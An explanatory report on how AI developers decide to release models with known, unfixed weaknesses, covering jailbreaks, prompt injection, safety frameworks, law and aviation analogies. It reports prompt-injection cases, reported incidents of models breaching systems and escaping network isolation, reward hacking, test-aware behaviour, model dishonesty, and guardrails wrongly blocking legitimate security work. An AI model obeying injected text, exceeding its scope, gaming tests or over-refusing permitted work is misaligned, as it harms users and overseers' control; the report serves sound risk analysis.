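# Criteria for deploying AI systems that have known, unfixed safety weaknesses

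## Releasing a model whose weaknesses are known and not fixed

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release and usually find ways in which they behave unsafely. Further training removes some of these problems, but others remain despite every attempt to fix them. The developer must then withhold the model, release it under restrictions, or release it generally with the problem unfixed. Companies now make this choice publicly. For example, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI told users of its browser agent that prompt injection attacks would probably never disappear, and it continued to offer the agent.

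Aviation and nuclear power have long-established methods for deciding how much danger to accept from an imperfect machine, but little of this has carried over to AI so far. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and found that developers apply their limits on acceptable risk inconsistently, often leave no margin for error, and seldom say how they combine several risks into one overall judgment.

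### The basic terms

A *known weakness* in an AI model is an unsafe behavior that the developer has found but not removed. Similarly, a van has a known weakness if its brakes fade on long descents and no mechanic has been able to fix them.

The firm fits a light that warns of hot brakes. The light is a *safeguard*, which in AI means any measure outside the model's own dispositions that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a filter on its answers, a monitor that watches its actions, or a rule about who may use it. Until the end of the month, the firm also lets only two senior drivers take the van, and only on flat city routes. This is *restricted deployment*, which in AI means using a model with limits on who may use it, for what, with which tools and data, how much, and for how long.

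Some chance of a crash remains even then. The risk that remains after all safeguards are in place is called *residual risk*. Some companies use the term formally. Under OpenAI's release framework, updated in April 2025, an internal advisory group assesses residual risk before recommending whether to deploy a model.

Suppose roadworks send the van over a hill, the brakes fade, and the bulb in the warning light has blown. This is a *combined failure*, in which the weakness appears and every safeguard meant to stop the harm fails at the same time.

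### Three weaknesses that developers release with

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining, and the model learns to decline similar requests. The knowledge behind the refused answers stays in the model, and an unusually worded request may still draw it out. Deleting that knowledge has also proved hard. Ziosi and colleagues report that such "unlearning" suppresses a harmful capability in most situations, but determined users can restore it with the right prompts or a little retraining. They also cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies.

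The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, although its experts now need longer to find them in some models. The research nonprofit FAR.AI found them in two of the four leading models it tested, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 published techniques, against each model, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity. It found 448 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a working one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. It found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of searching.

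These findings are compatible. FAR.AI used known techniques and describes its test as a floor, while AISI measures how long experts take to discover new ones. Developers can evidently make jailbreaks hard to find, though filters around the model may contribute as much to a good result as its training does. But a developer that searches for jailbreaks and finds none has learned only that its own effort wasn't enough to find one, which is weak evidence about what a more patient attacker would find.

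*Prompt injection* is an attack on a model's user in which the model follows an instruction hidden in material it reads. In a demonstration OpenAI published, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks an agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI found that attack with another model, which it had trained to attack the browser agent. The attacking model drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads a full record of how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the draft before trying again. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the injections that worked. This makes the agent more resistant but can't make it immune, because the agent has to read other people's text to be useful, and that text arrives through the same channel as its instructions.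 Attackers can try new wordings in many places, including emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after the Atlas browser launched in October 2025, several security researchers manipulated its agent with a few words in a Google Doc or a clipboard link.

The remaining weakness, which needs no attacker, is that agents sometimes go beyond their scope because doing so helps them complete a task. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, open pages and send messages. Its scope is what its user or developer has allowed it to do. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. Anthropic then found that its own models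 had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has made that finding.

Training is partly the cause of these weaknesses. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, the developer scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If a forbidden shortcut scores well, training strengthens that too, which researchers call reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, which recommend cleaning the training tasks, penalising models that exploit the test environment,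 and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. These measures help with shortcuts that somebody has noticed. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in deployment, so a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

The known incidents happened mostly in training and evaluation, some of them with safeguards lowered, so we can't assume they would be as frequent in finished products. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning training that makes a model act as its developers intend, to prevent harm.

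### Withholding, restricting or releasing generally

Withholding a model prevents harm to outside users but also denies them its benefits. In computer security, a withheld model may be the tool that the victim of an attack needs. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack on its servers, the guardrails of advanced closed models misidentified its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The investigators turned to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

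Withholding a model also hurts the developer. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round its network isolation on 20 September 2026, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged losing ground to competitors because of the pause, and that it has called for shared safety thresholds so that careful companies are not at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, but the incentive is real, because a developer that withholds a model alone may only lose its customers to a less careful one. Companies still withhold models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The developer's own staff often keep using a withheld model, and its weakness can still do damage there.

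Restricted deployment keeps some of a model's benefit but makes the model less useful. The forms Ziosi and colleagues list include gradual release, gated access and hosted access, in which the model runs only on the developer's computers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that some protective measures make models less useful. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is an example. By default it runs commands inside a sandbox, a set of limits on what a program can reach, and the sandbox blocks network access. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, this stops the agent from uploading a user's files, but also from downloading software that the work legitimately needs.

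The sandbox also does not stop everything. OpenAI describes how the agent could insert malicious code into a formatting tool already installed in the user's project. The user's editor might then run that tool outside the sandbox the next time the user saves a file.

General release brings the most benefit and exposes the most people. It also lets developers learn from attacks that an unreleased model wouldn't attract. OpenAI, for example, studies the attacks it observes against its products in order to harden them. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or tighten its filters overnight, but it can't recall open weights from other people's machines, and users can strip out the safety training. Even so, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.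 CBS News reports that they acknowledged the "real and distinct risks". Their argument has merit, and the Hugging Face investigation supports it, but it doesn't justify releasing the weights of a particular model with a dangerous weakness that only hosting can contain.

In December 2025 OpenAI kept its browser agent available and advised users to stay logged out where possible, check each confirmation request, and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to do whatever an inbox requires. The safety engineering hierarchy that Ziosi and colleagues take from international standards puts safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because people may not follow it. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that OpenAI was shifting responsibility onto users, and said agents were hard to justify for banking or confidential documents while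 the weakness remained. That is an argument for restricting agents by task, since one that summarises public web pages while logged out of every account can expose little private information.

### What a known weakness does to the safety argument

A developer that wants to release a model must argue that it is safe enough. Safety engineers call the full version of this argument a *safety case*. AISI uses a British defence standard's definition, which in short is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For AI models, the argument normally rests on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm.

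The arithmetic is what makes layers attractive. Take an agent that reads a hostile email, and let *w* be the probability that it follows the hidden instruction. Let *f₁* be the probability that a filter then misses the resulting action, and *f₂* the probability that the user then approves it by mistake. The probability of a combined failure is

*w* × *f₁* × *f₂*.

With invented values of 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 20,000. No single layer is impressive, and the product is small. (The multiplication holds only if each probability already takes account of the failures before it. A filter and a user may both miss the same well-disguised email.)

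A known weakness invalidates the estimate of the first factor, *w*. The value of 1 in 100 might be a fair average over many test injections, but an attacker keeps trying injections until one works and then sends that one to everybody. For those emails *w* is close to 1, so the probability of a combined failure rises to about 1 in 200, and the expected number of harms over 10,000 emails rises from one half to about 50.

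The safety argument then depends entirely on the remaining safeguards. To return to a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, the filter and the user together have to perform a hundred times better than before. For example, the filter might miss 1 bad action in 200 instead of 1 in 20, and the user 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10. They would have to do this while the model produces a hundred times as many bad actions. Users may check a suspicious request carefully if they see one a year, but may start approving them without checking if they see them daily.

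Some safeguards also reduce risk less than multiplying the layers' failure rates together would suggest. A monitor, for example, mainly detects harmful activity. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI designed its new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, which is fast enough to interrupt a long intrusion but far too slow to stop an email. OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring while it trains a model, and says that alignment and system-level controls matter more once the model gains wider access. Release therefore puts more weight on the model's own behaviour, which a known weakness has made less dependable.

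On the other hand, a developer that knows about a weakness can measure it, build specific safeguards against it, and keep the model away from tasks where the weakness would do serious harm. A developer that has found no weakness may have searched badly, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

### The questions to answer

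A developer that still wants to release the model has seven questions to settle, and their order matters. For example, setting the acceptable probability of harm before estimating the actual probability keeps anyone from choosing a limit to fit the estimate.

1. Which company rules and laws apply, and who has the authority to accept the risk?
2. When, how often and how badly does the weakness show itself, and can any restriction contain it?
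3. Which users, tasks, tools and data should the restrictions allow?
4. What is the highest probability of serious harm that the decision-maker will accept?
5. How likely are the safeguards to fail together, given that a single cause may disable several of them?
6. How might the failure rates change after release, as attackers learn and the developer updates the model?
7. On what date does the deployment end, and which warning signs should narrow or stop it sooner?

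## What company rules and laws require, and who may accept the risk

The most detailed rules on releasing AI models are the *safety frameworks* that developers wrote for themselves. A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, which safeguards it adds when a model has them, and who decides on release. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now have their own. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own rules may be breaking the law.

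### Which harms the frameworks cover

The frameworks deal with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, to meet new legal duties. It sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but OpenAI said at its publication that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of the company's approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems.

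Most known weaknesses can't do enough damage on any one occasion to reach any of the three thresholds. A prompt injection that sends a user's resignation, or even empties a bank account, falls far below them. For harms of that size, a developer has only general consumer, privacy and product law and its own judgment to guide it. The frameworks apply when a weakness could lead to greater harm, as when a jailbreak gets a model to help with a biological weapon. They are still useful for smaller harms because they show how AI companies write a *risk acceptance criterion*, the rule that sets how much residual risk is tolerable.

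### Acceptance standards written in words

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. Before OpenAI releases a High model, the model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company doesn't specify what probability of harm would be low enough.

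It does describe how it reaches the judgment. Staff list the plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned deployment, match each with safeguards, and choose a measure and a passing mark for each safeguard. They then report how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and what the evidence leaves out. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and may recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose tighter conditions.

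A weakness that remains after all this doesn't automatically block release. For misuse, OpenAI accepts any of three arguments, alone or together: that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or that the people with access won't misuse it. A model with a known jailbreak fails on the first argument but may still pass on the other two. That is reasonable if the monitoring or access control is strong enough to be the only safeguard, which is a much higher standard than serving as a backup.

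Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels until it has added enough mitigation. This framework also gives no number for "acceptable". The company promises a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the estimated risk and the limit. Its one example is that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

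The document also contains the most useful requirement in any of these frameworks for a developer with a known weakness. OpenAI must record why it considers the risk acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If the company releases an agent because a filter stops nearly all injected instructions, the record should name the events that would undo this reasoning, such as a published attack that gets past the filter or a new feature that lets the agent send money. Recording these events before release makes them harder to dismiss if they happen.

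This record is, in effect, the core of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, while the debate about applying them to advanced AI is still new. OpenAI's version has a gap for newly discovered jailbreaks. The company checks every six months whether to update its published safety report on a model, but considers no update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, and a jailbreak doesn't change them. A jailbreak would instead have to be covered by a separate promise to update the report when OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", and OpenAI itself judges when that has happened.

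OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A framework that assigns safeguards by capability level offers little protection when the company gets the level wrong. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the company's new monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

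Anthropic's policy recommends standards for the whole industry and lists the company's own plans next to them. If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". For this threat, Anthropic plans to maintain filters at least as robust as its first generation, controls on trusted users' access, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. It expects to meet the industry standard but doesn't guarantee that it will, because attackers keep adapting.

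This is looser than what Anthropic used to promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Now the company publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, addresses known weaknesses directly. It claims that "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, and that safeguards would likely prevent catastrophic harm from that misalignment. Separating the two claims is good practice because a reader can reject one and accept the other. But "low" and "likely" are hard to check, and two careful readers could agree on all the evidence and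 still disagree about whether it meets the standard.

Google DeepMind also relies on safety cases. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after a company governance body judged its safety case adequate. The word "adequate" has the same role in this rule as "sufficiently" has in OpenAI's.

### xAI's two numbers

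xAI did publish numbers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August of that year, set two conditions for deployment, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated them in December. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a public test called MASK.

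A limit of 1 in 20 sounds strict until somebody asks more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, a user who made *n* attempts would get at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That comes to about 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Real attempts aren't independent, which can make matters worse, because a user who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it on every question, whatever the model's average score. FAR.AI's 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 suggest this is the more realistic worry. The average also doesn't show which questions the model answers. A model that reliably explains the hardest step in making a pathogen could have the same score as one that reveals a few harmless details.

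The number also doesn't measure how often harm would follow. To estimate the probability of harm from an answer rate, xAI would need to estimate how many people would try, how much the answers would help them, and how often they would then succeed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, notes that the company didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. According to the post, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries even under jailbreaks, but about a week later the model complied with a plain request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. The post suggests that the test questions may have been unrealistic. Whatever the cause, a low score on a fixed set of questions did not show that the safeguard would block an obviously harmful request.

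The limit on dishonesty establishes even less. MASK tests a model with the same question twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to give a particular answer, and counts a lie if the two answers conflict. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI used the test as evidence about loss of control. The blog's author objects that it measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, and that a model hiding aims of its own could behave honestly throughout. The limit is also very lenient because evasive replies don't count as lies, so a model could have met it by lying 49% of the time and evading every other question. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%, with evasive and similar replies making up the rest.

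xAI then went over the limit. A week or so after publishing the August framework, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the same post. Its model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model, argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that people would use it mostly for coding. The post's author replies that the limit made no exception for such cases. The sentence stating the limit indeed made none. But elsewhere in the framework xAI reserved the right to release a model when the expected benefits outweighed a risk found by a particular benchmark. With that clause in place, the figure worked as a guideline that the company could override.

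The numbers no longer appear in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. xAI now promises to go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, "acceptable" with a safety margin. Dropping two poor measures does little harm to safety, but outsiders can no longer catch the company breaking its own rule as easily as the blog's author did.

### When a competitor has already released

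OpenAI and Anthropic both let a competitor's conduct affect their own requirements. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

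Anthropic's February 2026 change went further, committing the company to the stricter industry-wide standards only in scenarios where it can be confident that other relevant developers are keeping to them too. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that pauses alone may let the least careful ones set the pace, and may lose its own ability to do safety research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the change, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a rival had already released one as good or better. Google DeepMind has likewise presented its mitigations as recommendations for the industry as a whole. xAI's 2026 acceptance standard does not mention competitors.

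The argument has some force for misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from a second, so withholding the second may prevent very little harm. The argument has almost no force for prompt injection or for agents that exceed their scope, because those weaknesses harm the agent's own users and the systems it can reach. If a rival's email agent leaks its customers' files, a new agent with the same problem still puts its own customers' files at risk. A developer that uses its competitors' conduct to justify a deployment should therefore first say which harm it means. Even for misuse, OpenAI's third condition only requires it to be more careful than the developer it compares itself with, so the least careful company in the market still determines the minimum standard.

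### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. A signatory defines in advance its criteria for accepting each systemic risk, normally as measurable levels of capability. It adds a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards, and proceeds only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. A framework template from the research nonprofit METR (2025), based mainly on the Code, follows the same order, with separate steps for identifying, analysing and accepting risk.

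The Code requires developers to show their reasoning but lets them choose what level of risk is acceptable. This is why the 2026 documents from OpenAI and xAI are so similar. Both refer to acceptable levels, risk tiers and "appropriate safety margins", but neither states how large a margin is appropriate.

The US federal government has been trying to remove obstacles to AI development, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, while states have continued to pass their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as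 expert help with weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A restricted release to a few trusted customers therefore counts as deployment, but giving a testing company access to evaluate the model does not.

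The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes disclosure duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

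Neither the European code nor these two state laws forbid release at a stated level of risk. They mostly hold a company to what it has published. Because a precise limit is much easier to enforce than a promise of "acceptable" risk, developers have an incentive to be vague. There is no evidence that this is why xAI dropped its numbers, which it had kept in the December 2025 version written to comply with California's law. But a regulator that wanted numerical limits would probably have to ask every developer for them.

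California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may show how much the state can do after an incident. Even if a court accepted the attorney general's allegation about the 80 incidents, their number alone would not meet SB 53's definition. A model that escapes its sandbox and harms nobody has evaded control, but the state would still have to connect the escape with a foreseeable risk of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. Claims under more general laws wouldn't require the state to prove that connection.

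### Who may accept the risk

The American military has rules for who may accept a known safety risk in aircraft, ships and weapons. Under its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate each hazard by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. A table turns the two ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. Under Defense Department rules, a program manager may accept medium and low risks, a program executive officer may accept serious ones, and only the acquisition executive of the service or agency may accept high ones. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

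OpenAI's arrangement is flatter because its Preparedness Framework does not require larger risks to go to a higher authority. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk.

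Anthropic comes closer to the military pattern. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, lists escalating high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that elects part of the board. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the 2026 policy as giving the chief executive, another senior executive, the board and the trust a veto over major advances in capability. He also warns that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so relying on it ultimately means trusting the company. At Google DeepMind, the comparison found, one or more internal councils would review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. xAI assigns "risk owners" to particular risks, but its framework leaves unclear who makes the final decision to release a model.

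The people who accept the risk at these companies also gain from the release. A chief executive who delays a model may lose revenue, staff and investors, while the harm from releasing it would fall mostly on users and strangers. Military officials also have schedules and budgets to protect, which is one reason to send large risks to somebody further from the project. The bigger difference is that the military process includes a user representative, and none of the four companies has an equivalent. A developer could easily copy both features by deciding in advance who may accept each level of risk, and by requiring the agreement of somebody who speaks for the people exposed and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

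### Outside evaluators and disclosure

Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict of interest if they have enough access and the company doesn't control what they publish. Anthropic promises to use reviewers who know AI safety research, have an incentive to be candid, and have no major conflicts of interest. Its August Risk Report also includes a review by Claude of part of the risk assessment. That review may catch errors, but it isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. OpenAI's commitments are weaker. It "may" seek outside input, and it arranges independent tests when it decides a deployment warrants them and good testers are available. Neither company has to get an outsider's agreement before release.

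Companies also control how they describe outside tests. The AI Lab Watch post reports that xAI's first model card for Grok 4 attributed a test of the model's cyber capabilities to AISI. Within two days, xAI had removed the institute's name without announcing the change, but kept the claim that third-party testing showed the model to be less capable than a human professional. The post's author didn't know why xAI removed the name. Without it, readers couldn't ask the evaluator whether it agreed with the claim.

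Other groups assess the companies from published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) compares the frameworks with 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, to assess what the companies have committed to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) graded companies more broadly, across six domains. Anthropic came first overall, and OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it works with a wider range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The institute campaigns on AI risk and has its own views about how the companies should behave, but it isn't a competitor of the companies it ranks.

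These assessments can show that a company has no clear limit, but they are much less able to show whether a company keeps to the limit it has set. For example, xAI's 2025 framework had a numerical acceptance criterion, as reviewers usually want, but the company released a model that failed it.

Users learn less than regulators do. OpenAI publishes its reasons for major deployments and, for models above the High threshold, information about the safeguards, though it may redact or summarise this to protect safety or its intellectual property. Some secrecy makes sense, because a precise description of a jailbreak helps attackers. But a user deciding whether to connect an agent to a work inbox only needs to know that the agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in emails, roughly how often this happened in tests, and which tasks to keep it away from. OpenAI's advice to users of its Atlas browser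 described the weakness and some of the tasks to avoid, but not how often the attacks worked in tests. The frameworks don't require even this much disclosure, because the harm usually falls below their catastrophic thresholds.

### Proposals for shared limits

Both leading American developers now want rules that would bind their competitors too. OpenAI has called for shared safety thresholds, as described above. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether each argument is good enough. It would prefer national regulation, with countries aligning their standards of evidence, but suggests that auditors and standards bodies do this voluntarily in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier,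 Part 2*. He writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

The companies have a commercial interest in shared limits, because rules they already meet would cost their rivals more. Such limits would still remove the best excuse for lowering safeguards, which is that someone else already has, and would take the final judgment away from the person who profits from the release. Under Anthropic's proposal, though, the outside body would still have to judge whether an argument is "strong". Two such bodies could reach opposite verdicts on the same model unless someone first decided how much risk a strong argument has to rule out.

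## Describing the weakness and deciding whether restriction can work

Before building restrictions, the developer needs a written description of the weakness that is precise enough for somebody outside the project to tell dangerous situations from safe ones. "Sometimes follows hidden instructions" is too vague. Safety engineers start in much the same way. According to Feakins and colleagues, they usually identify hazards, assess and control them, set an acceptable level of risk, and document the result. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that treat a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at release.

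### The weakness record

AI developers have not agreed on a format for such a record, but seven entries cover the information needed for the later decisions. The table gives illustrative entries for a hypothetical agent that reads and answers email.

| Entry | Email agent that follows hidden instructions |
|---|---|
| What triggers the weakness | An instruction hidden in an email or a PDF attachment. Calendar invitations not yet tested. |
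| How often it appears in tests | 3 times in 300 attempts, or 1% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 2.9%) |
| Worst credible harm | The agent sends a confidential file to the attacker |
| Whether anyone can undo the harm | No, once the attacker has a copy |
| Whether anyone can see it in time | Only if the user checks each message before it goes out |
| Who can set it off | Anyone who can email the user |
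| Which safeguards it also weakens | The user's check, if the hidden instruction also makes the agent describe the message misleadingly |

The confidence interval matters because 300 attempts is a small sample. With three failures, the true rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be almost three times the measured rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation among similar attacks and can't be used to estimate the risk from calendar invitations, so the record should also list what the developer hasn't tested.

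The worst credible harm depends on the agent's access as much as on the weakness. If the developer connects the same agent to a payroll system, the worst credible harm changes from a leaked file to stolen wages. A developer should therefore write the record for a stated use and revise it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

Which restrictions are worth considering depends largely on who can trigger the weakness. Giving access only to trusted customers helps against jailbreaks, but it does little against prompt injection, which comes from outsiders, or against an agent that exceeds its scope on its own.

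### How airlines fly with broken equipment

Aviation probably has the most developed practice of operating with known faults. By default, American rules require everything that affects an aircraft's airworthiness to work before takeoff. *Minimum equipment lists* set out the exceptions. The US Department of Transportation dates their adoption for airlines to 1953. The lists exist because not every flight needs every item. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), gives the example of deicing equipment, which an aircraft can do without if it stays out of icing conditions.

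An airline writes its list from a master list for the aircraft type. The airline's list may be stricter than the master but never looser, and an FAA inspector must approve it. Each entry gives the number of that item on the aircraft, the number that must work before departure, and the conditions under which the aircraft may fly with the rest out of order. For example, maintenance staff may have to disconnect a faulty device so that nobody can use it, or the crew may have to fly lower or avoid certain weather.

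Each entry also has a repair deadline. The deadline is three days for category B items, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day of discovery. Each category A item has its own deadline. EASA (2014), the European regulator, uses the same intervals and reserves category D for equipment that the crew don't routinely rely on and whose absence doesn't add to their workload. In the United States, an airline can extend a category B or C deadline once on its own authority. It should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA may withdraw the privilege if the airline abuses it.

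Two faults that are tolerable separately may be dangerous together. An entry can therefore ban a combination by requiring another item to be working. For example, the entry for one landing light might require the other to work on night flights. These bans cover only the combinations that somebody thought of. EASA acknowledges in its standard preamble that a list is unlikely to account for every combination, and tells operators to consider how the remaining faults interact.

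AI developers could copy most of this. The default is the most valuable part because it puts the burden of justification on the developer rather than on critics. The treatment of combined weaknesses would also help. An agent that sometimes follows hidden instructions may be tolerable if the user confirms every action, and one that sometimes misreports its work may be tolerable on tasks that are easy to check. But an agent with both weaknesses can be tricked into an action and then misreport it to the user, so requiring the user's confirmation may not stop it.

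### Where the comparison fails

Developers rarely know as much about a model's weakness as engineers know about a landing light. The light has one function, and engineers know the few ways it can fail and which other equipment depends on it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the company's models as an "intellect we don't fully understand". The weakness a developer has found may be one visible part of a broader tendency, so a restriction based on the developer's description may not cover all of it.

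The lists also make exceptions to a design that engineers have already shown to be safe. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because none crashed in testing. AI models have no equivalent certification.

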